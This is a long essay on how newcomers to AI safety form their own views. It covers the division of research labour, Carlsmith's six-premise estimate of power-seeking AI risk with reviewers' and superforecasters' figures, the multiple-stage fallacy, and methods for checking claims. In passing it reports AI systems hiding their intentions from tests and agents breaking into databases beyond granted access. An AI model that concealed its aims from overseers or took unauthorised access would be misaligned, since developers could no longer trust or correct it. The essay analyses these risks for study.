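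| How the 20 chemists choose | X-rays | Models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| Everyone tries to win the prize | 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| Someone assigns them in the best way | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |

So ambitious chemists can do better as a group than chemists who care only about using the best method. But if a method needs many workers before it shows any promise, one person who switches to it gains nothing, and the community can get stuck on the other method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, because they take their students with them when they switch.

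Kitcher assumes that the chemists know each method's chances and can recognise a correct answer. Muldoon and Weisberg, in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, relaxed some of the idealisations in such models and sometimes got the opposite result. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether an answer is correct, which makes it harder to know when to stop dividing the work. Kitcher's argument still gives a good reason for some people to work on ideas that most of the field considers second best.

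### Scientists who share less

Kitcher's prize-seeking scientists work on a method because others have neglected it, even if they think it's worse. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman looked for a way to keep a community working on different methods while each member pursues the one they think is best.

He begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. Their credences that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour it try it, and both get results that count slightly against it, which happens 16% of the time. When all four share their results, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now tries the new treatment, and since using the old one reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result,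 her credence would have fallen only to about 0.56 and she would have tried again.

Zollman simulated larger groups. Each scientist started with a random credence, used the treatment that seemed better, and then updated on their own results and those of linked colleagues. A run ended when everyone had given up on the new treatment or everyone was more than 99.99% sure it was better. In one arrangement, the scientists formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. A third was a ring with one member linked to everybody. Zollman ran each arrangement 10,000 times.

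At every group size Zollman studied, the plain ring found the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often. In a rerun of the model with ten scientists, the ring succeeded about 97% of the time and the fully connected group about 89%. The fully connected groups were much faster when they succeeded. Zollman explains both differences by how results spread. In a ring, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, so others keep testing the treatment, but good results also spread slowly.

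Research on stomach ulcers took a similar course. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers dropped the idea for about twenty years. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't publish his results and the authorities fined him. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that bacteria cause most ulcers. It was reasonable for Palmer's colleagues to trust a large and careful study, but if fewer of them had read it, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

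### When sharing less stops helping

Zollman tested a very hard problem, in which the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. He claimed the ring would keep its advantage at other settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, checked this by varying the success rate, the number of scientists and the number of trials each scientist runs per round.

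With ten scientists running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Rosenstock and her colleagues never saw the connected group do better than the ring. They concluded that sharing less helps only when there are few researchers, each batch of data is small and the rival theories are hard to tell apart.

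AI safety plausibly meets those conditions on its largest questions, where researchers have little direct evidence. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody has a good sense of which real communities these models resemble. They also think there are better remedies than hiding data. Scientists can be more stubborn, keep exploring an option that looks worse, or insist on more evidence before dropping it. They can then avoid giving up too soon while still reading all their colleagues' work.

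Zollman's simulations also don't model deference, because the simulated scientists share experimental results but never learn one another's opinions. The results therefore don't show that people should ignore what experts believe. In the simulations, a group can abandon a good idea too early even when every member thinks independently, so telling newcomers to think for themselves may not be enough to prevent this.

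More disagreement is not always better, either. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that arrangements that keep a community diverse can also stop it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Zollman's review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), concludes that there is no simple relationship between how connected a community is and how reliable its beliefs are.

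### Who can do without an inside view

Nanda thinks research assistants, engineers and operations staff can do excellent work without a clear inside view. They can explain their situation to someone smart whom they trust and do what that person thinks best. Nanda also wants nearly every AI safety researcher with an idea for an agenda to have the money and staff to pursue it, even if he thinks the agenda is worthless. People help make this happen when they join the agenda that suits them best and defer to others on whether it is the right one.

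In his view, their main risk is losing motivation. If they stop trusting the person they relied on, or find the work dull, they have no reasons of their own to continue. How much this matters depends on the person.

Shah agrees that people without an inside view can contribute to projects when mentored by someone who has one, but he could not immediately think of anyone without one who was doing great independent research. In his *FAQ* for people entering the field, Shah (2021) distinguishes research leads, who often set agendas, from research helpers, who generally carry out projects that leads propose. With this division, leads need an inside view far more than helpers do. Shah later told Robert Wiblin in an interview that his team's main difficulty had shifted from finding the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things done inside a complicated organisation. That shift creates more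 work for people who are good at carrying out a plan.

After reading Shah's objections, Nanda agreed that he had undersold inside views for people who want to lead research. He had also been writing for people going into policy, operations and community building, who he said often feel strong pressure to form an inside view. Shah would ask less of them than of researchers. He wants them to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to a question they haven't heard before. One test he has considered is whether they can describe an experiment, in enough detail for a programmer to build it today, in which an AI system pursues a subgoal, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any goal.

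## How is a claim about AI risk broken into parts that can be checked?

Shah hopes people in the field can respond sensibly to questions they haven't heard before. To do that, they have to know which smaller claims the case for AI risk depends on. Nanda, in a later post of advice on forming inside views, called the search for these claims "zooming in". He split the claim that reducing the risk from AGI is valuable work into four: AGI will more likely than not arrive within fifty years; by default, it will probably want to do something that threatens humanity's existence; if it wants to, it will probably succeed; and people can do something today that makes this less likely.

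Each of the four is still a black box, as Nanda admits, and someone who takes all four on trust has gained no reasons of their own. But they can now say which one they doubt, look for evidence about it, and split it further.

### Six premises and a 5% answer

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) did this on a much larger scale. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research, and he hoped that laying out the argument would make it easier to disagree with productively. He covers roughly the first three of Nanda's claims but not the fourth, because he doesn't discuss what anyone could do to reduce the risk.

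Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He assigned a probability to each of six premises about what will happen by 2070.

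| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
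| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every probability after the first is conditional. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance of humanity losing power in a world where misaligned AI has already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Multiplying the six figures gives the probability that all the premises are true:

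0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith also explained his doubts. He gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do work that seems to need a planner. On premise 3, he expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. He also expected developers to find many problems in testing. To hide its intentions from them, a system would have to care about being deployed and avoid being caught. On premise 4, he expected smaller accidents to happen first and provoke a response.

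These estimates date from 2021, and Carlsmith never regarded them as stable. His total varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. When he put low and high values into all the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the individual premises.

### Where people disagree

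The overall probability is sensitive to small changes made to every premise. If each of six premises has a probability of 90%, the product is 53%, and if each has a probability of 80%, it is 26%. In conversation people might call both 80% and 90% "quite likely", but using 90% instead of 80% throughout roughly doubles the estimated risk.

Changing one premise at a time shows which ones could raise the estimate most. If Carlsmith became certain of either premise 3 or premise 5 and kept his other figures, his total would rise from 5.1% to 12.8%. Becoming certain of premise 6 would raise it only to 5.4%, because he already gave that premise 95%.

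Open Philanthropy asked others to review the report, and twelve reviewers' estimates are public. The lowest total was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The highest was more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who explained his estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Half of the reviewers gave 2% or less. Nanda, also a reviewer, gave 9%.

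The reviewers differed most on premises 3 and 5. Their probabilities for premise 3, that safe systems would be much harder to build, ranged from 0.1% to 80%, and Soares gave 95% to a slightly different version. Their probabilities for premise 5, that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power, ranged from below 1% to 95%. They also disagreed about when such systems would become possible, with answers from 10% to more than 99%, but the ratio between the highest and lowest answers was much smaller.

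Thorstad and Kokotajlo, for instance, nearly agreed on premise 1, at 75% and 77%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, about three million times Thorstad's. Most of that gap came from premise 3, where they gave 0.1% and 75%, and premise 5, where they gave 0.5% and 95%. Arguing about the speed of AI progress would therefore have done little to resolve their disagreement.

People can also agree on the total for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that the systems would be possible by 2070, but he thought serious failures would be very likely if the first three premises were true. The engineer was 90% confident that the systems would be possible but gave such failures only a 10% chance. If both learned that the systems would be possible by 2070 and changed no other answer,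 Wallace's total would rise to about 17% while the engineer's would stay below 3%, a difference that no one could have predicted from their totals alone.

### The superforecasters' answers

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to assess the same six premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023. Their median answers differed from Carlsmith's in an unexpected pattern.

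| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

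The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. So they thought people were more likely to build dangerous systems than he did, but they were much more confident that people would contain the damage. To change their minds, someone would have to argue about what happens after deployment.

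They gave a higher probability to a broader question. They estimated a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. This question allowed much more time, assumed that AGI had arrived, and didn't require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's six steps.

In 2023 Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' answers had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he did not move far towards them. The arguments in their written reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust them on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on premise 6, which he considers largely a question of ethics.

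### Can a long list of steps make a risk look too small?

The multiplication rule is a theorem, but people may still put the wrong numbers into it. Yudkowsky calls one common way of doing this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's list of "six stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump did win.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's description of how people go wrong when they split a claim into stages and multiply the probabilities. They often estimate a late stage from what they believe now instead of what they would believe if every earlier stage had come true, and even those who try to imagine this tend not to change their minds enough. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so someone who lists enough stages can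 bring almost any total probability close to zero.

An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose the truth of six premises depends on how competently the world handles AI. If the world is incompetent, each premise has a 90% chance of being true. If it is competent, each has a 10% chance. Someone who thinks the two worlds are equally likely would give each premise, taken alone, a probability of 50%. Multiplying 50% by itself six times gives 1.6%, but the right answer is

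½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

The missing step is to update on the earlier premises. If premise 1 is true, the incompetent world becomes nine times as likely as the competent one, which raises the probability of premise 2 to 82%. If premise 2 is also true, the probability of premise 3 rises to 89%.

Soares suspected something similar in Carlsmith's report. If people give about 50% to each of n steps to seem reasonably uncertain, their final estimate will be close to 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-step format.

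Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by writing a version with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This agreement offers little reassurance, because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. He also reversed the argument to estimate the chance that things would go well, and got 95%. Soares pointed out that this changes nothing, because humanity still survives if any one of the premises fails.

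He suggested listing instead the things that must go right for humanity to survive. These might be at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and work on it competently. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these gives humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, similarly complained that Carlsmith paid too much attention to avoiding a catastrophe and too little to reaching a state in which one had become extremely unlikely.

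Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival requires all three. People might solve an easy version of the problem even if they had less than twenty years or weren't especially competent. In his replies, published alongside Soares's comments, he argued that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, each part makes the prediction less likely. In his view, the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is difficult, and that people fail to deal with that difficulty.

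Carlsmith accepted that something might connect the premises, such as a rapid rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence in the world's response, or Yudkowsky being right about things in general. He also sketched a version of the argument with only two parts, that AGI arrives by 2070 and that the pessimists at Soares's institute are right about what follows. The second part is a question about whom to trust, so this version would be little use to someone trying to form an inside view. Carlsmith was also considering a higher probability for premise 5, since a world in which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control.

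The format probably lowers some estimates, though the evidence is thin. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% overall. In both cases the overall estimate is higher, as expected if Yudkowsky's account is right. But the superforecasters' comparison is weak, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' totals. Allowing for routes outside the six premises would also raise the overall estimate. Carlsmith called his total a lower bound for this reason, and would have added a percentage point or two.

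The number of premises seems to explain only a small part of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith. Soares gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed at the six premises and got 69%. His two answers differ by eight points, while he and Carlsmith were about seventy points apart on the same three premises.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method after Yudkowsky called his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and wanted the result to be high. He admits that in his first attempt the catch-all categories for "other" failures added up to 75%. He still thinks that listing steps is better than guessing at the whole, and notes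 that businesses get fairly good results when they predict sales by estimating how many customers will get through each stage. But a business can correct its next estimate by counting how many customers reached each stage, and nobody has such counts for premises 4 to 6.

### What if the probabilities themselves are uncertain?

Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 40%, but he could hardly have said why it wasn't 20% or 60%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked how being that unsure about every step affects the overall estimate. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that wanted to test its views on AI. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%. But he thought any average was misleading when the inputs might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so he preferred to say that the risk was more likely than not below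 3%.

To illustrate his point, suppose an argument has three steps, each with a true probability of either 10% or 90%. We think the two values are equally likely for each step, and the steps are independent.

| Steps at 90% | Chance that we live in such a world | Risk of catastrophe there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |

In seven cases out of eight, the risk is below 10%. In the remaining case it is nearly 73%, and this one case accounts for almost three quarters of the average risk of 12.5%. None of the four kinds of world has a risk equal to that average. Bates concluded that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. In this example, they could do that by studying any of the three steps.

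His 1.6% is harder to defend. He had averaged odds with a geometric mean, which gives very low values much more influence than an ordinary average does. In the example, that method gives about 3% instead of 12.5%. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what would justify using it to average over possible worlds. Another answered that it is often a good way to combine the forecasts of equally well-informed people, though others had disputed even that. Combining forecasts is a different task from averaging over possible worlds. If we have to bet on the catastrophe in the example, we should use 12.5%, because it would happen that often across many such situations.

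Other readers objected that Bates had varied the inputs to Carlsmith's model but kept its structure. One thought that including other routes to catastrophe would make the estimate substantially higher. Bates agreed that the chance of something going badly wrong because of AI was well above 1.6%, but was less sure about the specific scenario in the contest. He added that critics who spoke of many routes to disaster hadn't published a model he could use instead. That was a fair complaint, though the lack of a rival model doesn't make Carlsmith's structure correct. A different structure can also lower the estimate. In another essay, allowing either a solution to alignment or an AI catastrophe to come first cut the estimated risk by about a third.

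### What newer evidence can settle

Evidence about AI is easier to use when we know which premise it bears on. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adapted Carlsmith's premises for this purpose. It claims that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this on today's systems, and the result matters for premise 3 because a system that can tell it is being tested can more easily hide its intentions.

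Progress in capabilities mainly affects the probabilities of premises 1 and 2. In 2021 it was unclear whether anyone would want AI systems that make and carry out plans. Companies now sell AI agents that do this, so Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2 looks low, though these agents alone don't show that premise 1 is already true. Even if both premises became certain and his other figures stayed the same, his 2021 total would rise only to 9.9%. But those other figures might change too. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, so an earlier arrival should also make Soares more pessimistic about the later steps.

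Misbehaviour by existing systems is evidence about premises 3 and 4. The break-ins at outside databases that helped to change Robins's mind show that developers can build systems that people want to use but that also take access nobody gave them. However, the break-ins caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and breaking into a database to finish a task is very different from trying to gain lasting power over people. Such incidents also serve as warnings, and Carlsmith had doubts about premise 4 partly because he hoped people would respond to warnings. The same break-in can therefore be a reason to raise the estimate for premise 3 and, if people respond strongly, to lower the one for premise 4.

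How people would respond to a much worse accident is still disputed. Soares expects them to waste the warning. He points to Covid, which cost trillions of dollars but which he predicted would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but noted that much smaller disasters, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. Soares also doubts that there will be many warnings of this size, because he thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone.

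Philosophers still dispute the reason for expecting AI systems to seek power. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes it. He had already asked for a more positive argument on this point when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. If he is right, supporters of premises 3 to 5 lose their general reason for expecting systems to seek power on a catastrophic scale. They would have to rely more on the behaviour of existing systems, which are much weaker than the ones the premises describe.

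No experiment can settle premise 6, because it depends on what makes the future valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave it 50% because he thought systems beyond human control might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. Carlsmith said he hadn't thought about this premise very much. Someone who accepts his first five figures but prefers the superforecasters' 40% for the sixth gets a total of 2.2% instead of 5.1%, while agreeing with him about what AI systems and their developers will do.

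## How do researchers go about forming a view of their own?

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's six premises and copies his six probabilities is still deferring to him, though in more detail. To develop their own reasons instead of relying on someone else's numbers, people in AI safety ask researchers questions, write out arguments and look for flaws in them, and occasionally trace a claim back to its data. They disagree about how much of this to do before starting research.

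### Paraphrasing a researcher

Nanda relies mainly on conversation. He asks a researcher why, concretely, their work makes a catastrophe from AI less likely. Then he puts the answer into his own words, asks what he has got wrong or left out, and tries again until the researcher accepts his version. Correcting a summary is easier than explaining a whole theory, so the researcher finds the gaps quickly. Nanda finds some himself, because saying something he doesn't understand feels awkward. People who can't summarise on the spot can write up the conversation later and send it for comments.

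He also asks about cruxes, which are claims that would lead a researcher to work on something else if they changed their mind about them. Some researchers chose their topic because it is fun or suits their skills, so their choice is little evidence of how important the topic is.

Nanda recommends writing a short summary of each piece one reads, in one's own words. He guesses that this doubles the time spent on a piece and gives ten times the benefit. He also advises people to understand a view before judging it. He suggests taking its assumptions as given and, if a step looks doubtful, writing "assume this is valid" beside it and carrying on. Otherwise it is easy to nod along without noticing a flaw, or to dismiss a strange idea too soon.

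Shah doubted that understanding a view can be separated so neatly from judging it. He had trouble picturing someone who could predict how a colleague would react to new evidence but couldn't evaluate the colleague's view. He roughly agreed with a milder version of the advice, to try hard to make an expert's view work before rejecting it.

Predicting a researcher's views is a harder test than summarizing them, because people can accept a vague summary out of politeness. One writer, who had talked individually with about 75 people on AI safety and governance fellowships, proposed the prediction test in 2026. The learner picks a researcher who has published a lot, studies their work for about five hours a week, and tries to predict what they would say about a new question, and why.

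### Exchanging reasons instead of dates

People in the field often argue about when AGI will arrive. Ben Pace thinks they should compare the models behind their dates. In *A Sketch of Good Communication* (2018), he describes two people who start with different models, talk until each understands the other's, and only then combine what they have learned into a new probability.

An invented example shows why the order matters. Two researchers both expect AGI in 30 years. One thinks it needs six more major advances, at a rate of one every five years, and the other thinks it needs three, at one every ten years. If they compare only dates, they will believe they agree. But suppose the first has studied the rate of progress carefully and the second has studied what is still missing. Combining the first researcher's rate with the second's number of advances gives three advances at five years each,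 or 15 years. If their strengths are reversed, the answer is six advances at ten years each, or 60 years. Averaging their dates gives 30 years in both cases.

A person whose model gives 30% may hear an expert say 60% and simply adopt that number. Pace considers this the worst outcome, because the person has discarded their own model and can no longer notice that the expert's answer puzzles them. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* describes this as deferring "destructively", but grants that the new number may be slightly more accurate. The commenter suggests keeping an independent impression alongside an all-things-considered view, but finds that the two tend to blend over time. Pace's objection doesn't apply to someone who uses the expert's 60% to place a bet and keeps working on the model that gave 30%. Pace also accepts that a logistics team in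 a hurry may have to settle on a number without exchanging models.

A single probability can also hide how little of it comes from a model. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives the example of the number of people who will be doing original AGI research in fifteen years. Its author has no idea what that number will be, but any predicted date for AGI depends on it.

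### An hour with a blank page

Nanda suggests a writing exercise that needs no reading. The researcher sets a timer for an hour and writes the case for AI safety being the most important problem to work on. If they run out of things to say early, they go back over whatever seems confusing or dubious, write down every counterargument they can think of, and repeat. In his later advice, Nanda adds a five-minute version for a single claim, in which the researcher lists as many objections as possible, good or bad, and then keeps the ones that hold up.

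Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a longer procedure based on writing in *Learning By Writing* (2022). He picks a claim that would be important if true, reads one to three of the best-known pieces on each side, and immediately writes down a bold answer. Then he lists the weaknesses in his own case, reads about the one most likely to change his mind, and rewrites the answer, sometimes arguing for the opposite side. He repeats this until he can't easily find more problems, and only then asks other people to look for them.

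His example is the claim that human life has improved steadily throughout history. He first wrote that it had, and that prehistoric hunter-gatherers were very violent. Looking for weaknesses, he noticed that all his charts came from books that might have left out contrary evidence, and that he knew little about other parts of hunter-gatherers' lives. So he tried arguing the reverse, that hunter-gatherers had better mental health and more equality between the sexes than any later society. He eventually rejected both claims. He concluded that hunter-gatherers were violent, but that violence probably got worse after people took up farming, before declining at some unknown later point.

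Karnofsky writes early because a question like this splits into more sub-questions than anyone could read about. Once he had a draft, he could see that studying another chart of the last few centuries wouldn't change his conclusion, while reading about hunter-gatherers might. He finds the process exhausting and far less pleasant than reading. About half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts or conventional wisdom anyway.

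Nanda's hour of writing shows people what they already believe and where they get stuck, but it gives them no new facts. In Karnofsky's procedure, people use the same kind of draft to choose what to read next.

### What it costs to check one claim

Even someone who follows Karnofsky's procedure takes most facts on trust. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, he describes going further by suspending trust in other people's judgement and digging into one narrow question until he can keep up with experts on it. His main example, from GiveWell's early years, is whether giving people insecticide-treated bednets is a cheap way to prevent malaria.

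The usual case for bed nets rests on randomised trials. A respected review of them concluded that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect. Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the original studies. None of the trials used the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out, and the latest ended in 2001. Some of the researchers visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used their nets, which charities don't do.

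He and his colleagues therefore had to find out whether modern nets work as well in ordinary use. They gathered scattered data on usage and on mosquitoes' resistance to insecticides, visited distributions, and asked charities for their records. Some people told them that malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets. In at least one case, the figures behind this claim were estimates from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria.

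The standard case for nets held up fairly well. Karnofsky concluded that people probably used their nets as intended 60–80% of the time, about as often as in the trials, though he still worried about insecticide resistance. He told a reader that the work had taken at least dozens of hours, and maybe hundreds, spread over years. He also came to believe that nets help mainly by killing mosquitoes, but admits he can't remember how he and his colleagues concluded this. Someone who checks a claim without keeping notes may later end up trusting their own past judgement.

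Karnofsky says that 99% of what he believes still rests on trust of some kind. Most people can investigate only a handful of claims this way, so they need to know which of their beliefs they haven't checked.

### Checked, argued or borrowed

Researchers can keep track of why they believe a claim by splitting it into parts, as in Nanda's "zooming in", and labeling each part "checked", "argued" or "borrowed". "Checked" means they have examined the evidence or run the test. "Argued" means they can give reasons and answer objections but haven't tested it. "Borrowed" means they believe it because someone else does.

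The table shows how an invented newcomer who can program might label the parts of the claim that training could give a capable system goals its developers did not intend. She borrows one part from the interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, held with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024.

| Sub-claim | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes a network in ways that raise its score | Checked | She has trained small networks and followed the calculations |
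| Different goals can earn the same score in training | Checked, in a toy case | Her maze program always found the exit in one corner; when she moved the exit, the program still went to that corner |
| People who score a system can reward the wrong behaviour without noticing | Borrowed | A 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which she knows from a course |
| Developers' tests could miss an unintended goal | Argued | Tests cover some situations, and two goals may lead to different behaviour only in others |
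| Highly capable networks will have goals of their own | Borrowed | Nanda, who takes it on trust himself |
| Developers will build highly capable systems mainly from neural networks | Borrowed | Three of the four experts who discussed it in *Big Picture AI Safety* |

Her maze result doesn't support the fifth sub-claim, because the program may only have learned to move up and to the right, which hardly counts as having a goal. That sub-claim is worth her next few weeks of reading, because the whole claim fails without it and the person she borrowed it from had also borrowed it from someone else.

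Naming the source also makes a borrowed claim easier to correct. The course materials of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online programme, once said that the agent in the 2017 experiment had learned to "deceive" the human evaluator. A Finnish data scientist named Ada objected in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022) that the evaluators had simply been bad at labelling images. The course's designer rewrote the passage to say that the agent's behaviour had misled the evaluator, and added that agents of the time were probably not capable of deliberate deception. A newcomer who had noted the course as her source would know which entry to change. Karnofsky often checks summaries against their sources, and is surprised by how often he finds them unfair.

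It can be hard to tell whether a belief is "argued" or "borrowed". A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warned that technical reasons can disguise trust in the speaker, and suggested asking whether the speaker would have mentioned counterarguments they knew of, and how one came to be talking to that person. Another check is to imagine learning that one of the reasons is false. If that wouldn't change the belief at all, the reason probably wasn't supporting it.

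### Research first, or reading first?

Nanda thinks people form views by doing research, talking to others and hearing criticism, and that shutting oneself away to think is a mistake. He suggests spending ten hours on a small project and writing it up, whether or not it succeeds. In the long run, he suggests spending about 10% of working time on strategy and forming views, and more when a big career decision is near.

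Shah replied that he had formed his views the way Nanda warns against, by locking himself in his room for months and thinking about safety. He read and talked with other junior graduate students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He also did some research during that time, but considers it mostly irrelevant to his views. He says that someone who works on learning from human feedback will come to understand that topic, but can't run experiments on AGI to find out whether it threatens humanity.

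Much of the disagreement is about which view a newcomer needs. Nanda wants researchers to aim for a view of their own specialty, and Shah agrees that doing the work will produce one. Shah thinks a broader view helps people choose a specialty. But he considers it reasonable to defer to others on that choice and build only the narrower view.

Shah also doubts that splitting a claim into parts is a good way to begin, because finding the right split is hard. A beginner's first attempts will probably be bad and change over time. He and his fellow researcher Buck Shlegeris split even the question of why to work on AI safety in different ways. Shah finds the method more useful for extending a view that is already fairly detailed. The six rows of the newcomer's table may therefore leave out something important. She can still use them to see what she has borrowed, but she should expect to redraw them.

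The 2026 writer's conversations suggest that a few months of research often aren't enough to form a broad view. The writer thinks a large fraction of fellows couldn't explain step by step how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, mentors usually want help with their own projects, and future employers want to see a finished paper. Fellows are also embarrassed to admit that they don't know why very capable AI would be dangerous. These are impressions from informal chats, mostly with people in governance, and the writer admits to fitting the description too. The impressions don't contradict Nanda, who expects forming a view to take years.

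The writer goes further and says that anyone who isn't deeply confused about AI risk has probably not examined their assumptions. One reader replied with a short argument, which the reader considered neither deep nor confusing: if people build something that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and is cheap to copy, they will lose control of the future. This argument assumes that nobody can control something much smarter than themselves, which other readers immediately disputed. The exchange partly supports the writer, though a person can know exactly which assumption is uncertain without being confused about the rest.

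The experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* were divided as well. Some said people in AI safety had done too little independent thinking. A handful objected to the project because they thought people in the field already spent too much time on theories of how their work would help.

### What the first-hand accounts can show

No published study appears to have compared these methods. The evidence for them is testimony, mostly from people who found them useful. One LessWrong reader said that Karnofsky's posts on writing and research had applied directly to their work. In *Will AI end everything*, a speaker reported that after she took an audience through her own estimate of the risk, listeners most often said the talk made them feel able to think about such things themselves. She joked that this might be because her attempt looked easy to match. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers to different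 methods and test how well they predict what an expert will say, but this would measure how well they understand the expert, not whether either of them is right.

Ada followed much of the usual advice and still didn't form a view, which makes her account valuable. She had a master's degree in computer science and several years' experience in machine learning. For a long time she avoided the question, telling herself that she didn't know enough or wasn't talented enough to help. Meanwhile, a friend had become less worried about AI because Ada, who knew the technology, didn't seem worried.

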